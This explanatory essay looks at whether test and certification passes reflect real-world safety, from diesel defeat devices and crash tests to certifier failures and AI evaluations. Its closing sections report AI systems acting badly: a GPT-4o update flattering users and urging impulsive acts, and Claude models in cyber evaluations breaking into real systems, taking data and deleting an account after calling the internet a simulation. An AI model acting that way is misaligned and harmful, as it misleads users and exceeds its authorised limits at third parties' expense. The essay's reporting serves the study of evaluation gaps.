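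The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, except on hilly rural stretches. This showed that a car could meet the limit in ordinary driving. Because the researchers tested only one car of each model, they could not rule out a faulty vehicle, and exhaust measurements could not show what the software was doing. Their results led regulators to question Volkswagen, which offered other explanations for more than a year before it admitted the truth.

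Volkswagen's software was in 11 million vehicles, and the company has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. In 2020, the High Court ruled against Volkswagen in a case brought by English owners. The cars would have failed the test in the mode they used on the road, which Mr Justice Waksman called "a fundamental subversion of the test and the objective behind it", Auto Express reported.

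### Tuning a car to the test

After the scandal, governments tested other manufacturers' diesels and found high emissions that were harder to judge. Britain's Department for Transport reported in 2016 that it had found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's, but the Euro 6 cars it tested emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, six times the laboratory limit. German officials found that cars exceeded the limits even in variants of the laboratory test, such as a run under hot conditions.

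Many manufacturers had programmed their cars to recirculate less exhaust in the cold. The test room was never colder than 20°C, so this had no effect on a car's result. The usual explanation was that soot builds up at low temperatures and damages components. Manufacturers had grounds for concern, since between 2003 and 2007 Renault recorded about 6,000 incidents a month involving the recirculation systems on its older diesels, though not all of them affected safety.

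Much of this tuning was lawful. Both sides in the English litigation accepted that the emissions limits applied only in the laboratory test. Cockerill added that the European regulation did not require manufacturers to do better than the test required, or to control emissions as well as the technology allowed. The regulation did ban "defeat devices", roughly any feature that senses driving conditions to adjust the emissions controls and makes them less effective in normal use.

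The parties disagreed about how far this ban went. On the owners' reading, a car would break the law if it briefly recirculated slightly less exhaust at −10°C, which would make nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel illegal. Some manufacturers' arguments would have allowed almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

Cockerill interpreted the term "defeat device" narrowly. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. Owners could not win merely by showing that the controls worked less well on the road. The claimants' law firm, Leigh Day (2026), counted unlawful devices in only three of the 20 sample cars.

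Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, summarised how those devices worked. One Mercedes model had a function that affected the engine's coolant temperature, with a timer that let it run for slightly longer than the laboratory test. Two Peugeot-Citroën models could split the main fuel injection in two. The conditions that activated this feature coincided with the most demanding part of the laboratory test, but in a road test it ran for one second. Cockerill accepted that the feature's primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still found it unlawful.

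A wider definition would have covered more cars. The owners calculated that it would have let them prove unlawful devices in 12 of the 20, although the court noted in its summary that most of the individual allegations would have failed anyway.

Whether a manufacturer cheated or tuned the car to the test makes no difference to people who breathe the fumes, but it does affect blame. A manufacturer that cheats deceives the authority, whereas one that tunes its cars may be doing what the rules allow. Regulators can punish cheating under existing rules, but they have to change the test to stop tuning. A European Parliament committee warned in the 1990s that "Manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle."

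### What road tests changed

The European Union began adding road tests in April 2016. At first, authorities only monitored the results, but from September 2017 new models had to undergo a road test before approval, and binding limits came in gradually. Testers attach portable equipment to the exhaust and drive for 90 to 120 minutes, with about a third of the distance each in towns, on rural roads and on motorways. The drive does not follow a fixed speed pattern, so software cannot recognise the test by matching the car's movements to one. The tests also cover a wider range of temperatures than laboratory tests.

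The laboratory test changed too. The new cycle is about twice as long as the old one, and its hardest acceleration is nearly double.

Engineers can still design around road tests. The rules restrict temperature, speed and the mix of roads, so a manufacturer could tune a car to those conditions and let emissions rise outside them. The first binding limit also allowed a car to emit 2.1 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. But a car tuned to a wide range of ordinary driving is much closer to what regulators wanted than one tuned to a laboratory test.

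Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from early Euro 6 models. Some of that improvement may be due to better equipment, which manufacturers were developing anyway. Software updates to older cars are also relevant, because they left the equipment unchanged. All the leading manufacturers in the English case had issued updates that let some of their cars recirculate more exhaust in a wider range of conditions, without changing the official estimates of how fast the emissions equipment would wear out. The owners argued from this that the danger to the engine was less serious than the manufacturers claimed.

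### Approval as an excuse

When owners sued, manufacturers could point out that a public authority had approved their cars. Much of the litigation concerned "temperature windows", software that fully recirculates exhaust only within a certain range of outside temperatures. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group AG* (2023), a buyer who had paid €29,999 for a used Mercedes in 2014 sued the manufacturer. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the European rules protect individual buyers as well as the public, so buyers can claim compensation if an unlawful device has caused them a loss. The court also noted that an authority may approve a car without having been told about the software.

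On 26 June 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed buyers to claim for a manufacturer's negligence, unless the manufacturer had made an unavoidable error about the law. A manufacturer could try to prove such an error by showing that the approval authority had accepted the device, or would have accepted it if asked. An approval could therefore excuse a manufacturer even if the device was unlawful.

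Two Volkswagen buyers challenged this position in case C-666/23. One car was built with a temperature window, and the other received one in a software update. On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a manufacturer cannot escape liability on the ground that the authority approved the type of vehicle, or even the device itself. According to the court's *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025), approval does not necessarily mean that the authority agreed with the manufacturer that the device was lawful.

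The ruling removed the excuse, but compensation remained modest. National courts may deduct the value the owner got from using the car and cap the award at 15% of the car's price, as long as the award adequately compensates for the loss. For the used Mercedes, the cap would be about €4,500. Van Campenhout reported in *Volkswagen Liable for Defeat Devices, Top EU Court Rules* that Volkswagen expected little effect because few diesel lawsuits were still pending in Germany.

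In England, Mercedes argued that Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, had already decided whether its cars contained defeat devices, and that English courts had to accept that decision. This would have worked rather like American pre-emption, with approval in another country ending the claim before trial. Constable (2024), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, rejected the argument. According to Legal Futures' *Round one in dieselgate litigation goes to claimants*, the expert witnesses had said that KBA approval would not prevent such a claim even in Germany.

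Constable distinguished between challenging an approval and suing over a product. An English court could not declare a German approval invalid, a step that would disrupt the sale of cars across Europe. But it could award damages for a defect in an approved car, just as a patient could sue over a harmful drug that a regulator had authorised. Constable also gave the example of safety glass, which by law must reduce the danger of injury "as far as possible" if it shatters. If approval settled whether the glass met that requirement, people injured by the glass could not sue on the ground that it fell short.

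The KBA's findings against Mercedes had more force. The parties agreed that when the KBA had ordered a recall because a car contained a defeat device, its finding bound the English court unless Mercedes overturned it on appeal in Germany.

In 2024 the owners established that the manufacturers could not use approval to stop the case, but this helped them less than it had seemed it would. Under Cockerill's narrow definition, most manufacturers did not need that defence, because they had passed the test without a device designed to recognise it and the regulation required little more. Critics think that Cockerill departed from European case law, according to Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in ‘behemoth’ diesel emissions litigation*. She refused the owners permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal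 in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) announced that they would.

Constable had meanwhile let the damages trial go ahead against Mercedes alone. Mercedes has told the court that it owes the owners nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

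### Crash tests and the passenger's seat

Manufacturers tune cars to crash tests too. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them. In 2016, the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating of "good" on the driver's side.

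Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a "good" rating on the passenger side. Three of the others would have been rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The barrier pushed 33 centimetres further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. Some of the others looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger less well, so a buyer could not have seen their weakness even with the bumper removed.

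Nobody had broken any rules. The institute had tested the driver's side first because every car has a driver, and its researchers thought it acceptable for manufacturers to start there too if that meant better protection for drivers sooner. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good. The comparison with the SUVs is rough because these were different cars, but it fits the pattern in emissions, where manufacturers improved what the authorities had begun to measure.

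The same thing happened with the back seat. By 2022, nearly all new cars did well in the institute's older frontal test, which had a dummy only in the driver's seat. The institute then put a second dummy behind the driver and tested 15 small SUVs. Two earned a good rating and nine earned a poor one.

In these cases, manufacturers may not have known how badly their cars would perform outside the test. Ford knew more about the Pinto, a small car it sold in the 1970s with the fuel tank behind the rear axle. Ford argued, correctly, that the car met every federal safety standard in force when it was built, but until the 1977 model year no federal standard tested whether the fuel system could survive a rear collision. When Ford itself crashed prototypes from the rear at 34 km/h, the tanks moved forward, punctured and leaked. Its engineers had identified inexpensive changes that would have reduced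 the danger.

Juries reached different verdicts about the Ford Pinto. In California, a car hit the stalled Pinto Lilly Gray was driving from behind, killing her and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. Two years later, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in another Pinto. Ford had argued that the car met federal standards and was comparable to other small cars of its time. The verdicts are hard to compare because one trial was civil and the other criminal, and the jurors heard different evidence. But in both cases, the federal standards had not required a test for the danger that killed people.

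Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, falsified the test results themselves. In December 2023, an independent committee reported 174 new irregularities in the company's safety tests, affecting 64 models and going back to 1989. In some crash tests, employees had set off the air bags with a timer, so the tests did not show whether the car would detect a collision and trigger them. Kia's air bag had allegedly failed at that stage in the Texas case. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules.

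After Daihatsu was found to have falsified tests, Japan's transport ministry withdrew approval from three models, but later tests found that nearly all the others met the standards. Falsified tests are therefore weak evidence that a product is dangerous, but they do mean that nobody can rely on the pass and the company has to test the product again.

### Evidence that crash ratings predict deaths

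Crash tests still give useful information about real crashes. The IIHS compared its ratings with 14 years of American crash records. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good in the older frontal test were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The difference was larger for the test in which a barrier hits the side of the car. Drivers of cars rated good in that test were 70% less likely to die in a crash on their side, after researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

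The institute was evaluating its own tests, but Swedish researchers reached a similar result for Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives cars up to five stars. They studied two-car collisions, where both drivers are in the same crash, so any difference in their injuries is more likely to come from the cars. Occupants of five-star cars had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than occupants of two-star cars, though with a wide margin of error. Their risk of injury of any severity was only 10% lower.

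Crash tests have some advantages over the old emissions test. A manufacturer can design software to behave differently in a laboratory, but it is much harder to build a steel frame that is strong only during a test. A frame that holds up against a barrier will usually help in similar crashes at somewhat different speeds and angles. Crash tests mislead mostly when the danger lies somewhere they don't measure, such as the passenger's seat or the fuel tank.

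These results justify giving a good rating some weight in court, but less than they may seem to. They are averages across many models and crashes, so they do not show that a particular car had no defect. A car with a 70% lower risk of death from side impacts could still have a faulty seat belt. The results also concern ratings that rank cars from poor to good, whereas a legal standard usually has only a pass and a fail.

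### Data that would settle the question

To check whether a test predicts how a vehicle behaves in use, researchers need records of the same harm outside the test. For a diesel emissions test, this means NOx measured on the road from ordinary owners' cars. For a crash test, it means deaths and injuries in the type of collision the test imitates. Someone other than the manufacturer should choose the vehicles, because a manufacturer could pick its best ones.

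Researchers need products that did badly in a test to compare with those that did well. Compulsory standards make this difficult because products that fail are kept off the market. Researchers can instead compare cars that barely passed with those that passed easily, or models from just before and just after a standard took effect. Ratings are easier to study because people can still buy cars with poor ratings.

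The amount of data needed depends on how common the harm is. A diesel emits NOx on every journey, so three cars were enough to reveal a huge gap between test and road emissions. Deaths are much rarer. If 200,000 cars of one model are on the road and 40 drivers die each year for every million cars, the model would have about eight driver deaths a year. A similar model with a 46% lower risk would have about four, and chance alone could easily produce that difference in a single year. Researchers therefore have to combine many models or wait many years, by which time the manufacturer may have replaced the design.

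A quicker check is to change the test slightly and see whether the results hold. Testers can start with a hot engine, lower the temperature by ten degrees or crash the other side of the car. If performance declines gradually, the original result probably reflects how the car was built. A sharp drop suggests that the manufacturer designed for the exact conditions of the test, whether or not it meant to deceive.

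Researchers should also repeat the comparison once manufacturers have had time to design for the test. A new test may rank existing cars accurately, because nobody built them to pass it. A few years later, a good rating could mean only that the manufacturer strengthened the part that the barrier hits. The IIHS's good driver-side ratings in 2016 were accurate for drivers, but its own passenger-side crash tests showed that they were a poor guide to how well the cars protected front passengers.

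## Can certifiers be trusted when a pass is valuable?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can publish poor crash ratings without losing customers, because insurers fund its tests. Most private certifiers depend on the manufacturers they judge, which choose them, pay their fees and can hire a different certifier next time. Even without bribery, a certifier that fails many products may lose business to one that fails few.

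Suppose a certifier cares only about money and is deciding whether to approve a product that should fail. If it approves the product, it keeps the client's future fees, F, but with probability p someone discovers the mistake and the certifier loses D through damages, a ruined reputation or a withdrawn licence. The certifier therefore expects to profit from approving the product if F > pD.

Legal protection for products that pass can tip this balance. If a developer expects $40 million in claims and a pass would bar half of them, the pass is worth $20 million to it, so it can afford to pay a lenient certifier well, which raises F. Protection may also lower p, because lawsuits are one way to expose bad certificates, and a court that dismisses a claim at the start never orders anyone to hand over the test records. Giving verifiers immunity, as a bill called the FRONTIER Act would, lowers D.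 Ball's plan to end clients' protection when their certifier loses its licence would have the opposite effect.

The four disasters below show what goes wrong when certifiers fail and who bears the consequences. They don't show how often certifiers fail, because all four are cases of failure.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world. European law required a certificate from a "notified body", a certifier designated by a member state, and let the manufacturer choose which one. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV examined the design dossier, which specified a medical silicone gel, and audited the quality system that was supposed to keep production in line with the design. PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, and the health ministry recommended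 that women have the implants removed as a precaution.

TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. PIP therefore had time to hide the drums of industrial gel.

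PIP did not hide all the evidence. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that the auditors had looked at purchase orders for raw materials. From 2002 PIP had bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. TÜV replied that nobody could have seen this at a glance, because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and might have had stocks left over. An auditor would have had to compare purchases with output, and TÜV thought a certifier needed to do that only if it already suspected the gel. The court disagreed because it considered a shortfall that large to be a warning sign in itself.

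The court's findings also bear on the conflict of interest. Staff of TÜV's French sister company took part in nearly all the audits. That company had done business with PIP since 1997, had grown steadily closer to it, and even set the fee that PIP paid the certifier. Its auditors repeatedly found problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. This doesn't prove that the fees caused the leniency, because PIP was also deceiving the auditors, though auditors with no business to lose might have asked about the gel.

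While the implants were on sale, distributors relied on the certificate, and their contracts with PIP listed the European safety mark as a feature of the product. After the scandal PIP was insolvent, so the women sued TÜV, which the law required to carry liability insurance. TÜV argued in its defence that it had done what the rules required of a certifier.

The outcome depended on the country. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. German courts rejected the claim, partly because they thought certification was not meant to protect patients. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), holding that a notified body such as TÜV is there to protect the people who end up with the device. It has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices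 or read business records, but it must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply. Whether a careless certifier owes patients money is a matter for national law, and Schmitt still lost in Germany.

French courts took a decade to decide whether TÜV was liable. In 2013, a court in Toulon ordered it to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV not at fault in 2015, but the Cour de cassation set that decision aside in 2018. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) did the same in May, and the Cour de cassation upheld most of the Paris ruling two years later. It found the Paris court's decision to date TÜV's fault from September 2006 hard to reconcile with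 the missing gel purchases of 2004, and sent one distributor's claim back to be reconsidered.

Many of the women have received interim payments of only €3,000 to €6,000. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported an average award of €16,555 in one group of 13. With hundreds of thousands of possible claimants, even small awards could make D very large. But a liability that no appeal court recognised until 2021 could hardly have deterred the auditors who visited PIP in 2004.

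### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding panels were thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, which burns fiercely. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body that charges manufacturers for its work, had certified the panels in 2008 and treated them as meeting Class 0, the British standard for how far flame spreads across a surface.

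Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into box shapes called cassettes, which were used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic, the manufacturer, had test results in which the cassettes performed far worse, but did not give those results to the BBA. In 2014, Celotex, which made the insulation behind the panels, passed a large fire test with the help of fire-resistant boards placed at critical points in the test wall. The testing laboratory's report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation for tall buildings.

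The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that both manufacturers had been dishonest. It also blamed the certifier, the BBA, for being too willing to accommodate its customers and for failing to manage the conflict between attracting business and examining products rigorously. The inquiry found the laboratory complicit in the Celotex test.

Firms that worked on the tower said they had relied on the manufacturers' documents. The inquiry rejected this excuse and criticised the architect and the cladding contractor for failing to check whether the materials were suitable. It had no power to decide legal liability. A group of companies and public bodies, including Arconic, had already settled civil claims from about 900 people in 2023 for around £150 million.

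### The Boeing 737 MAX

A public certifier can depend on a manufacturer too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA supervises these employees, but the manufacturer pays them.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Late in development, Boeing extended the software to work at low speeds, and two of its technical pilots misled the FAA staff who were deciding how much training airline pilots would need. The manuals did not mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

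Boeing's chief executive responded by defending the certification process and saying the company had followed it. A congressional committee that investigated the crashes was more critical. Its 2020 report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA had perceived undue pressure.

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of the money went to airlines, and $500 million went to the families of the dead. Boeing later accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash. The families had little hope of recovering anything from the FAA, because the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government cannot be sued for carelessly certifying an aircraft. A law Congress passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf.

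### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, more than 250 people died in a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. A local firm had carried out the inspection for RINA.

The factory had barred windows and locked exits, and many workers could not escape the fire. Auditors could have found these dangers without business records or laboratory tests. KiK, the German discount chain that bought most of the factory's clothes, pointed to earlier audits that had raised no serious concerns about fire safety. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but that does not explain why so many people were trapped.

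KiK agreed in 2016 to pay just over $5 million to survivors and bereaved families. A German court rejected a separate claim against KiK in 2019 because the claimants had sued too late. RINA denied responsibility and declined to sign an agreement that came out of mediation in Italy. TÜV is the only certifier in these four cases that courts have made pay on a large scale.

PIP, Arconic and Boeing's pilots all kept information from their certifiers, and even an honest and well-paid auditor may miss what is withheld. In Karachi, nobody seems to have inspected properly. Changing who pays the auditor should help more with poor inspections than with withheld information, and an experiment in India has tested whether it helps.

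### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

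Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and assigned about half of them at random to the new rules for two years:

- The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
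- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the actual pollution from chimneys and pipes.

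Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen it, so the drop is not explained by better auditors joining the scheme. Auditors in the scheme still reported suspiciously many smoke readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

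Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom punished plants that were only slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator cut off power to plants, or threatened to close them, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

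Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also became more accurate, even at plants outside the scheme, which is tentative evidence that the rechecks helped. Without rechecks, random assignment might have left plants free to bribe whichever auditor they got. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors too.

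The study is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can make a pass unreliable and that a regulator can fix much of the problem. It did not vary the value of a pass, so it does not directly test whether legal protection makes certifiers more lenient. The reform made auditors' reports more honest but did not broaden what they tested. In the warfarin case, a second team repeating the auditor's work would have got the same good results on the same 2,000 single questions.

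### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Developers arrange most outside evaluation of advanced AI models. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. They decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. They provide only "the minimum information necessary", partly to protect trade secrets and the model itself. Some assessors check how the developer ran its own tests, as the warfarin auditor did. Others use their own methods or lend expertise the developer lacks. There are few qualified organisations, no agreed technical standards and no settled way to fund the work.

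Some evaluators charge the developer, while taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a non-profit research group, has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. But a government institute or a non-profit still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and may hesitate to publish something that could lead the developer to deny it access to the next one.

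The term "third-party" can hide these differences. In *Going pro?*, a discussion paper on AI auditing, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company, and call an auditor the company hires "second-party". The Frontier Model Forum uses "third-party" more loosely. It even allows that a developer's own staff could carry out open-ended assessments if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams running the internal tests. This resembles Boeing's arrangement with the FAA.

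| | The four cases | Gujarat's new system | Outside AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Usually the company under test | Researchers, at random | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | Usually the company under test | A central fund | Developers, taxpayers or donors |
| What the evaluator sees | Often what the company chose to show | Readings from scheduled visits | What the developer agrees to share |
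| Who rechecks the work | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, by surprise | Nobody routinely before release |

Two differences from the four cases should make AI evaluations easier to trust. First, anyone can test a public model after its release, whereas a patient cannot check the gel in an implant. Outsiders still cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, or monitoring systems they never see. Second, passing an evaluation has so far given AI developers little legal protection, which leaves them less reason to shop for a pass than they would have had under the first version of California's SB 813.

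The new rules deal with only part of the problem. SB 813 bans payment that depends on the findings, but a developer can presumably still hire a different certifier after a harsh report. Anthropic still picks its own external reviewers, though its governing trust must approve them. Neither arrangement creates a fair chance that someone else will soon repeat the test, which is what made false reports risky in Gujarat.

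### Repeating the experiment with AI

Researchers could run an experiment similar to the Gujarat one on AI evaluators. For some evaluations, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator as usual. For others, a public body would assign an evaluator at random and pay it from a common fund. A separate team would repeat a random sample of evaluations from both groups, with the same model and the same access. If evaluators chosen by developers gave many more passes that the second team could not reproduce, that would be good evidence that the conflict of interest matters for AI. If the rates were similar in both groups, the worry would be much weaker.

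If false passes were as common as in Gujarat, at 29% under the old system and 5% under the new one, the experiment would need only about 40 rechecked results in each group to detect the difference four times out of five. But that assumes the results are independent, and we would learn much less from 20 tests of one model by one evaluator than from 20 tests of different models. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so researchers would probably have to include smaller developers, whose evaluators may face different pressures.

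A cheaper check would be to look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If evaluators often report scores just under a developer's danger threshold, and repeat tests produce scores spread on both sides of it, someone is probably misreporting the results. This check would require developers to publish exact scores and set their thresholds before testing. They would also have to disclose evaluations they commissioned and then dropped, because a developer that hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favorable report can mislead people even if all three are honest.

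Neither study would show whether legal protection makes certifiers more lenient. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same evaluators' work before and after a law raised the value of a pass, or in states with and without such a law. California's scheme may eventually provide some data, but it gives a pass so little weight in court that a full liability shield could still make certifiers more lenient even if researchers found no change there.

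## Do AI evaluations show how a model behaves after release?

Even an honest, well-paid evaluator can measure something that has little to do with how people use a model. Researchers checked car tests against emissions on the road and deaths in real crashes. AI developers can make a similar check with records of conversations, and OpenAI published one in July 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about which tools the model had used.

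One of OpenAI's usual tests uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a kind of banned content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, this test had correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The researchers also took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

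The older test is still useful for showing how a model copes with unusually difficult prompts. But a developer whose model did better on it could not honestly promise that users would see fewer failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, calls the difference between performance in tests and in the real world an "evaluation gap". Several separate errors contribute to it.

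### Hazards left out, and the GPT-4o update

The warfarin developer erred by leaving a hazard out of its tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

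OpenAI had similar trouble in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company trains its models by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the measure that kept flattery in check.

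Before release, OpenAI's update did well in automated evaluations of its skills and behaviour. The safety evaluations tested mostly for harm that a malicious user could do. The small group of ordinary users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some experienced staff who talked to the model thought it "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and released the update.

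The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. It was endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call", added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good.

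Having passed its safety tests is a weak excuse for OpenAI, because the tests did not cover flattery and some of its testers had doubts. Its monitoring worked well, but flattery is easy to notice when millions of people receive it. A fault that doubles one patient's dose in the second week of a conversation could go unnoticed for months.

Evaluators may also overlook certain users. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their models as if every user were a typical adult. A security researcher will recognise a manipulative message that a child takes for friendly chat. Their concern also extends to users such as an elderly man who manages his own medication. They base their argument on a catalogue of incidents, which cannot show how many evaluations have this gap.

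### The simulations that were real

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during four cybersecurity evaluations. In each one, the model had to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the test environment, which an outside company had built, connected to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal in such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three cases, and Anthropic found the fourth in August.

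| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but included in the exercise |
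| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped | A simulation, until it recognised that the system was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying and failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures because the models had described the internet as a simulation, but by September it had changed its mind. Its staff replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it generally continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

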